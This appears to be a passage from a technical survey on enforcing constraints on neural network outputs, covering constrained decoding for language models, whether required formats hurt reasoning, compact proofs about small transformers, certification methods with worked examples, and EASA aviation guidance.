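Park and colleagues define grammar-aligned decoding as sampling valid texts in proportion to the model's probabilities. To do this token by token, the decoder has to multiply each token's probability by the probability that the model would produce a valid text after that token (0.01 and 0.9 in the example). Nobody can compute these second probabilities exactly for a large model, because that would mean summing the probabilities of an enormous number of possible continuations.

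Their algorithm, ASAp, learns these factors from its own samples. It starts as ordinary masking, with every factor set to 1, and records how much probability the mask removes along each text it generates. In the example, the first sample will probably start with A. ASAp then lowers A's factor to 0.01, so the weights become 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, and the next sample has only an 8% chance of starting with A. After the first sample that starts with B, that chance becomes exactly 9%. Park and colleagues prove that the factors converge to the correct values as the number of samples grows.

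Real grammars have far more branches. In Park and colleagues' tests, the distribution barely improved on some problems even after 2,000 samples. ASAp's samples were correct 38% more often than those from masking on one type of program-writing task, but 73% less often on another. Matching the model's distribution more closely improves correctness only if the model gives correct answers higher probability than incorrect ones.

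Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do the learning in advance. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar to predict, from the parser's current state and the candidate token, whether the finished text will be valid. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the output is still guaranteed to have a valid form. They compared the methods on 14 small grammars for computer arithmetic, using Mistral-7B. The divergence in the table measures the distance from the correct distribution and is zero for a perfect match.

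| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM, simplest full version | 0.04 | 2.5 |

ASAp would improve with more samples, but running it to convergence took too long for the comparison. On a full grammar for database queries, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took three to four seconds. SHIM's advantage was less consistent on these queries, and on one of them plain masking was closer than SHIM to the correct distribution. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were correct more often.

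Other methods fall between masking and ASAp. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the two differ only in how far they go back after hitting an invalid token. Masking goes back one token, while ASAp returns to the start. The paper's method usually goes back to a recent point where the model was uncertain, which makes it faster than ASAp but less exact.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

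Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps. In *Let Me Speak Freely*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that requiring a format such as JSON considerably weakened this reasoning. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. "JSON mode" is an option for requesting JSON in general, while a strict schema guarantees particular fields.

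| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The strict schema, which gives the stronger guarantee, hurt performance less than JSON mode did, and on the last task it beat free text. JSON mode did worse partly because, on the last-letters task, every JSON-mode response from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before writing any reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

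Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding, argued in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or mentioning JSON. Scoring also mattered, since one set of recorded free-text answers was marked 35%, 57% or 61% correct depending on how a program extracted the answer. Kurt gave Llama-3-8B one clearer JSON prompt for the last-letters task, and its accuracy was 77% with masking and 73% without. An independent blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, calls the rebuttal very compelling but still finds that structure can hurt performance.

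### A theorem about restrictive grammars

Banerjee and colleagues prove that some grammars limit what a language model can compute. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in one token, after a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can simulate such a pass for inputs of any given length. Such circuits probably cannot determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. This limit follows if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NL are different, which is widely believed but unproved.

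Letting the model write intermediate steps before the answer removes the limit. For any step-by-step computation, some transformer can carry it out at one token per step, and some grammar permits these steps while still requiring a valid final answer. As with monotone ReLU networks, the loss of expressivity comes from how the engineer enforces the constraint, not from the constraint on the answer.

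The theorem covers only grammars with finitely many valid texts. It does not apply to a JSON object whose free-text "reason" field can be any length, so it cannot explain losses that occur when the reasoning comes first.

CRANE, the paper's decoding method, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, applies the grammar until the closing marker, and then lets it write freely again. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on word problems that use variables instead of numbers, so the answer is a formula. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers and valid formulas, and the average number of tokens.

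| Model | Free reasoning, no grammar | Grammar throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 / 82 / 155 | 29 / 99 / 27 | 38 / 94 / 159 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 / 95 / 164 | 26 / 98 / 36 | 33 / 95 / 170 |
| QwQ-32B | 43 / 87 / 223 | 38 / 91 / 34 | 46 / 88 / 238 |

CRANE was the most accurate for every model, but it used five to seven times as many tokens as applying the grammar throughout. It also produced fewer valid formulas, because nothing forces the model to write the opening marker. In a second test, which involved translating sentences into logic, the grammar allowed reasoning inside comments. Applying the grammar throughout raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 32% to 39%, and CRANE raised it to 46%.

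### Accuracy, validity and latency in 2026

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, with these average results:

| Setting | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
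| Format requested, with masking | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the request. Masking lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points and made far more of the outputs valid. Some outputs were still invalid, probably in part because some reached the length limit.

Nguyen and colleagues found that masking consistently helped when the prompt and format stayed the same. When scoring answers, Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted text, while Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if a program could not extract it in the required format. The second measure is more relevant to software that has to read the output, and it favours masking.

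Some of the masks in Nguyen and colleagues' tests also contained information about the answer. On the last-letters task with four names, the mask required exactly four letters, so a model about to stop after three had to add another. Constraints like this improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. They help only if they are correct, since requiring four letters would exclude every correct answer to a question with five names. Constraining the reasoning was less reliable. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6%.

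Both studies support reasoning first and formatting afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering freely and then reformatting in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. For Qwen3.5-9B on the last-letters task, Nguyen and colleagues measured 77% accuracy when the model reasoned inside JSON and 91.6% when it reasoned freely first, with masking in both cases. The older Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside JSON.

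Three of the four small commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost no accuracy on average when asked for a specific format. But when a mask enforced the XML format, the accuracy of one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, fell by 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The mask guaranteed a valid answer field but did not ensure that it contained an answer. The model had no such problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly on that format.

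Measurements of speed vary even more. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary prompting on school mathematics problems. In Özgü and colleagues' tests, however, masking was slightly faster than unconstrained generation, at 3.0 seconds per output compared with 3.4. The software, the grammar and the length of the output all affect the time, so engineers have to measure it on their own systems. The accuracy figures come from small commercial models and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

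### Proofs about small transformers

A mask does not depend on what the model has learned, so it cannot guarantee a correct answer. A proof based on the model's weights could, but even tiny transformers are hard to verify because they use operations such as attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a model works to shorten proofs about its performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and no other layers between input and output, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. By studying the weights, they found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by 5 gets nearly 500 times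 as much.

The model has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The longest proof runs the model on all of them. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the model is correct on (3, 7, 9, 5), it is enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as (3, 3, 9, 5) and (7, 7, 9, 5). The shortest proofs replace parts of the calculation with approximations and assume the worst case for the remaining error.

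| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Same, without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum such as f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately lets y take a different value in each, which is the same kind of error that loosens interval bounds. The correction averages g over z and moves that average into the first term, so that most of the effect of y is in that term.

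These proofs bound average accuracy over all inputs, so they do not establish a hard constraint. The 95.3% bound allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the models make about 13,000 on average. Scaling the proofs up is difficult because worst-case errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the bound on the error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation for why such errors cancel out.

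Later work has extended compact proofs to models trained on modular addition and related algebraic operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle. It explores using an auxiliary network, which breaks a model's internal values into simpler features, to help find proofs.

Other certificates apply to larger models or more realistic components but prove less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify properties of attention, such as which tokens receive the most, within a bounded neighbourhood of a single input. In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) takes language models with up to 3 billion parameters, replaces parts of them with simplified versions, and certifies how far these can differ from the originals on a chosen set of prompts. This could help engineers check an edited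 model against the original, but a close copy of a model that gives false answers would also pass.

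## Choosing a method and reporting its guarantee

The kind of constraint usually narrows the choice of method more than the size or purpose of the network does. No method can prove that a network satisfies a constraint that can't be written as a formula, and correcting outputs one at a time can't enforce a constraint that compares two inputs. The choice among the remaining methods then depends on accuracy and computing time.

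### Six questions

Engineers can make most of the decision by asking these questions in order:

1. Can anyone write the constraint as a formula? If not, as with "do no harm", there is nothing to prove, and the engineer has to rely on training, filters and measured failure rates. Part of a vague rule may still have a formula. Nobody can prove that a payment assistant is helpful, but its software can guarantee that every payment goes to an existing account.
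2. Does the program know the permitted set when it runs, and can it quickly find a permitted output close to the network's own? If so, a projection layer is usually the best choice, because its guarantee does not depend on the weights and holds for networks of any size. Image classification fails this test. The permitted output is the correct class, and a program that already knew it would not need the network.
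3. Does the constraint compare outputs at different inputs? Monotonicity and limited sensitivity do, so they need a suitable architecture or a proof about two copies of the network.
4. How large is the network? This matters mainly if the engineer is considering verification. Verifiers now settle most questions about networks as small as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance prototypes within two minutes. For larger networks, the number of parameters is a poor guide, so it makes sense to try a verifier on some typical cases before redesigning anything.
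5. What does one violation cost, and could someone cause it deliberately? The answer determines whether a low violation rate is good enough.
6. Is there a safe fallback? A backup controller, a slower conventional program or a person can take over when a certificate is missing. Without a fallback, an answer of "unknown" leaves the machine with no safe action.

A rough calculation can help answer the fifth question. Suppose a hard guarantee worsens predictions enough to cost 2 cents per use, and each violation costs €10. The guarantee is then worth having only if the network would otherwise violate the constraint more than once in 500 uses. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random tests without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, half the break-even rate. If a violation costs €1 million, the break-even rate is one in 50 million, and the equivalent test would take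 300 million samples. The calculation doesn't apply when there is an adversary, who can reuse one violating input to cause as many violations as they want.

### The methods side by side

The figures below come from tests on different tasks and computers, so they indicate the rough size of each trade-off but can't be used to rank the methods. The projection figures come from Min and Azizan, the certified training figures from De Palma, and the Lipschitz network figures from Chiron and colleagues.

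| Method | Guarantee | Training cost | Cost per query | Accuracy or expressivity lost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | None on new inputs | Little extra | None | Varies with the weight of the penalty | New inputs resemble the training data |
| Random testing | Violation rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | None | None | None | Samples match real use, with no adversary |
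| Randomised smoothing | Stability within a radius, at a stated confidence | Usually training with noise | 1,000 to 100,000 runs of the network | Detail that the noise hides | The engineer deploys the smoothed classifier |
| Verification after training | Proof for the whole input set, if the verifier finishes | None | None for a global constraint, a new proof per input for a local one | None | Rounding errors stay within the margin |
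| Certified training, then verification | Proof for some inputs (64% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255) | An attack and a bound at every step | Up to 600 seconds | About 7 points, compared with adversarial training | As for verification |
| Lipschitz architecture | Stability within a radius, computed for each input | Extra work to control the weights | Almost none | About 15 points on CIFAR-10 with L = 4 | L is a true upper bound |
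| Monotone architecture | Monotone at every input | Little extra | Almost none | Severe for non-negative weights with ReLU alone, otherwise unclear | The right inputs are monotone |
| Projection layer | Every output permitted | 22 minutes instead of 1.3 | 6.7 ms instead of 0.3 ms for the test set | No loss of universal approximation under affine limits | The limits are correct and some output meets them |
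| Runtime shield | The backup alone stays safe | None | One backup command and a comparison | Commands must stay close to the backup's | The model of the machine is accurate |
| Constrained decoding | Valid form, if the text is complete | None | From no extra time to about 8 times as long | 1.6 points beyond the loss from requesting a format | A grammar describes valid text |

Verifying a network after training does not reduce its accuracy, but it does not improve the network either. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. For instance, a linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, it can be certified only against small perturbations. Adversarially trained networks are robust but hard to certify.

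### A power-dispatch network

Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to set the output of three power stations whenever demand changes. The stations can produce up to 100, 80 and 50 megawatts (MW), and their total output must equal demand. One transmission line carries half of the first station's output and a quarter of the second's, and it can carry at most 60 MW.

Every limit is affine and available to the program at run time, so the operator should train the network with a projection layer. If demand is 180 MW and the raw output is (110, 60, 40), the stations would produce 210 MW and the first would exceed its capacity. The nearest permitted output is (95, 50, 35), which adds up to 180 MW and puts 47.5 + 12.5 = 60 MW on the line.

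HardNet's formula does not work here because it accepts at most three rows of constraints for three outputs, and the total, the three capacities and the line make five. Even without the line, n stations have n + 1 rows, one more than HardNet accepts. Min and Azizan mention formula-based repair layers designed for power flow, but these accept only particular affine constraints. An iterative projection such as Πnet accepts all five rows. It satisfies the total exactly but the capacities and the line limit only approximately, so the operator should lower the line limit slightly, for example to 59.9 MW, and check every output before using it. If an output fails the check, a conventional solver takes over.

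The operator should reject a penalty, because it would leave the total slightly different from demand. Verifying an ordinary network would fail for the same reason. With three stations, the solver would be fast enough for every request, and the operator would not need a network. The network becomes useful on a large grid with many similar problems to solve.

The main remaining risk is that the layer enforces the wrong limits. The formula for the line is a linear approximation, and its coefficients change when another line fails. The stations can produce 230 MW together, but the line limits them to 210 MW. If demand is higher than that, no permitted output can meet it, so the operator needs a separate plan.

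### A credit score that must rise with income

Suppose a lender wants an applicant's score to rise with income when everything else stays the same. This constraint compares two applicants, so a projection layer cannot enforce it. The lender should choose an architecture that is monotone in income and pass the other inputs through an ordinary network first. On the loan-default data, the best architectures of this kind were slightly more accurate than networks verified after training. They also need no new proof when the lender retrains on recent repayments.

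The architecture also has to let the score level off as income rises. With non-negative weights and ReLU alone, the score is convex in income, so an extra €1,000 could never raise the score less at a high income than at a low one. The minima and maxima in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* avoid this limitation, as do several other designs.

These architectures guarantee only that the score never falls as income rises, and a constant score would also satisfy that guarantee. To make the score rise, the lender can add a small fixed amount to it for every €1,000 of income. Rounding can still hide very small differences in income, so the lender should state the smallest difference that the guarantee covers.

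A penalty would be simpler but usually leaves some violations. Verification is realistic for a small network, but the lender would have to repeat it after every retraining.

The guarantee can still fail if another input depends on income. Suppose the network also reads the ratio of the loan to income, and computes

score = 0.5 × income + 60 × ratio,

with income in thousands of euros. For a loan of €20,000, raising income from €40,000 to €50,000 lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.4. The score falls from 20 + 30 = 50 to 25 + 24 = 49, even though the network is monotone in its income input. The lender can avoid this by giving the network the loan amount instead of the ratio. Another risk is that applicants exaggerate their income, since doing so can never lower their score.

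### An image classifier facing small perturbations

A company sorts photographs into ten classes and expects some people to alter them slightly. It needs an answer within a fraction of a second, but a person can look at doubtful cases. A Lipschitz network suits these requirements because it gives a certified radius with every prediction. The company accepts a prediction if the radius is at least 36/255, and otherwise sends the photograph to a person.

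In Chiron and colleagues' test, the network with L = 4 classified 78.2% of images correctly, and 62.1% of images were both correct and certified. Some of the 21.8% it got wrong may also have been certified. With similar results, the company would accept between 62.1% and 83.9% of photographs, and in the worst case only 74% of the accepted predictions would be correct. The true figure is probably higher, because wrong predictions tend to have smaller margins, but the company should measure it on labelled photographs.

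Adversarial training alone would resist known attacks better, but a new attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing takes too long here, but would be reasonable if the company could wait a minute for each answer. If the company can wait and the attacker may change every colour value by up to a fixed amount, certified training with branch and bound is a better match.

The remaining risk comes mostly from changes outside the certified radius. Brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves it a distance of about 5.5, or 39 times the radius of 36/255. The certificate does not cover such changes, even those a person would barely notice.

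### Combining methods

The tank controller from earlier shows how a penalty, a projection and a proof can work together. The tank must hold between 2 and 8 litres, so the permitted commands at level h run from 3 − h to 9 − h. A penalty in early training brings the raw command f close to this range, which makes lost gradients less likely. A projection layer then guarantees the limits by computing

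P(f) = f + ReLU(3 − h − f) − ReLU(f − 9 + h).

Verification can check requirements that these limits do not cover. Suppose the level must never rise when it is already above 6 litres. The next level is h + P(f) − 1, so the corrected command must be at most 1 whenever h is above 6. The projection does not guarantee this, because it permits commands of almost 3 when h is just above 6. But it consists of two ReLUs with affine inputs, so a verifier can treat it as one more layer of the network.

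The engineer has to verify the network together with its correction, because a correction can destroy a property of the raw network. A controller that always adds 4 litres is monotone, but the upper limit cuts its command to 3 at h = 6 and to 2 at h = 7.

Statistical guarantees also weaken when combined. If an argument depends on three bounds, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%.

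### Guidance for aircraft

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), which certifies aircraft, recommends matching the evidence for a system to its safety risk and to how much people rely on it. EASA suggests asking applicants what the system is not for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect problems after deployment. It also suggests that a software tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. This principle would favour verifiers that produce proofs for a separate program to check.

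EASA's main technical guidance is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA asks developers for measurable bounds on a network's performance on new inputs, and for verification of the trained network against its requirements. EASA also acknowledges that the bounds from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods meet these objectives. For now, each applicant must choose and justify a method.

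The guidance is still changing. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. In November 2025, it had separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

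The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also worked since 2019 on a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. A presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in August 2026 *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described the standard as forthcoming. EUROCAE has planned a companion report with supporting information for June 2027.

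### Two aircraft networks

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* follows EASA's guidance by combining a network with a lookup table of its errors. The program uses the network only if the table does not contain the current input. The study, from the German Aerospace Center, applied this to two simplified collision-avoidance systems.

| | Horizontal manoeuvres | Vertical manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
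| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct without the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and table | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer on a processor | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

A less accurate network needs a larger table, and so more memory, but the combined system is still guaranteed to be correct at every input checked.

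However, the guarantee covers only a grid of inputs, and the program moves every real input to the nearest grid point. If the 41 bearings on the horizontal grid are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so the real bearing can differ from the stored one by up to 4.5°. An earlier version of the method avoided this gap by verifying whole boxes of inputs. The full version of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network, so the sizes above are weak evidence of how large a certified product would be.

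Airbus has tried verification on a network that takes images directly as input. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied a prototype that labels what is near a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The prototype has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the researchers checked whether those answers stayed the same under noise and under changes in brightness and contrast.

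Noise can change each of the 1,024 pixels separately, but a brightness change adds the same number to all of them. Elboher and colleagues therefore represented brightness as one extra input, so the verifier has only one dimension to search. They treated contrast in a similar way. A network that withstands a large change must also withstand every smaller change of the same kind, and they used this to settle 59% of the noise and brightness questions without running the verifier. The verifier still had to answer 13,231.

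Each question had a time limit of more than six hours, and each image had a limit of 80 hours. All the contrast questions finished, but the analysis of noise and brightness timed out for 48 images. The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The proofs cover only the chosen test images, and Airbus does not plan to use this version of the network in its products.

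EASA reached a similar view of the tools in a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The project applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The methods produced useful evidence on stability and intended behaviour but needed further development to handle larger networks.

A formal guarantee does not ensure public acceptance. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that two-thirds of respondents to an EASA ethics survey rejected at least one proposed use of AI. Their concerns included accountability and the limits of AI performance, and a proof about a network's outputs does not establish who is responsible for them.

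### What to report

A guarantee is useful to other people only if they know its conditions. For the power-dispatch network, a report could state the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input set | Demand from 0 to 205 MW, with all lines in service |
| Tolerance | Total within 0.01 MW of demand, line limit lowered to 59.9 MW |
| Arithmetic | Projection in 32 bits and final check in 64 bits, with named hardware and software versions |
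| Share left undecided | Share of test requests that failed the final check and went to the solver |
| Time limit | 100 projection steps |
| Assumptions about the environment | Demand readings are accurate to 1 MW and the line coefficients match the current grid |
| Reasons to check again | Any change to the grid, the limits or the software |

The software versions matter because of rounding, which is why Ladner and colleagues fixed theirs for the 2026 verification competition.

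The undecided share needs a clear denominator. Elboher and colleagues calculated their noise and brightness results from the 1,097 images that finished. If 80% of those had passed a given test, the share of all 1,145 images, including the 48 unfinished ones, would lie between 76.6% and 80.8%. The proven share would be 65% of the whole test set, which also includes the images that the network misclassified.

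Reports on certified training should also say how the engineer chose the settings and, as Kaulen and colleagues recommend, show the whole trade-off curve.

After a change, some guarantees still hold and others need new work:

| Change | Proof about trained weights | Non-negative weights for monotonicity | Projection layer | Sampled violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New proof | Still holds | Still holds | New samples |
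| Rounding weights to save memory | New proof | Holds if no weight becomes negative | Still holds | New samples |
| New hardware or software | Recheck rounding | Recheck rounding | Recheck rounding | New samples |
| Inputs outside the old range | New proof | Still holds | Holds if a permitted output exists | New samples |
| Different output limits | New proof | Not affected | Update the layer | Recount violations |

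An engineer can sometimes reuse an old proof after retraining a network. Suppose the limit is 1, and the proof showed that the old network's output never exceeds 0.95 on a given set of inputs. If a verifier can prove that the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most 0.05 on those inputs, the new network also stays within the limit on them. This is most likely to work when retraining has changed the weights only slightly.
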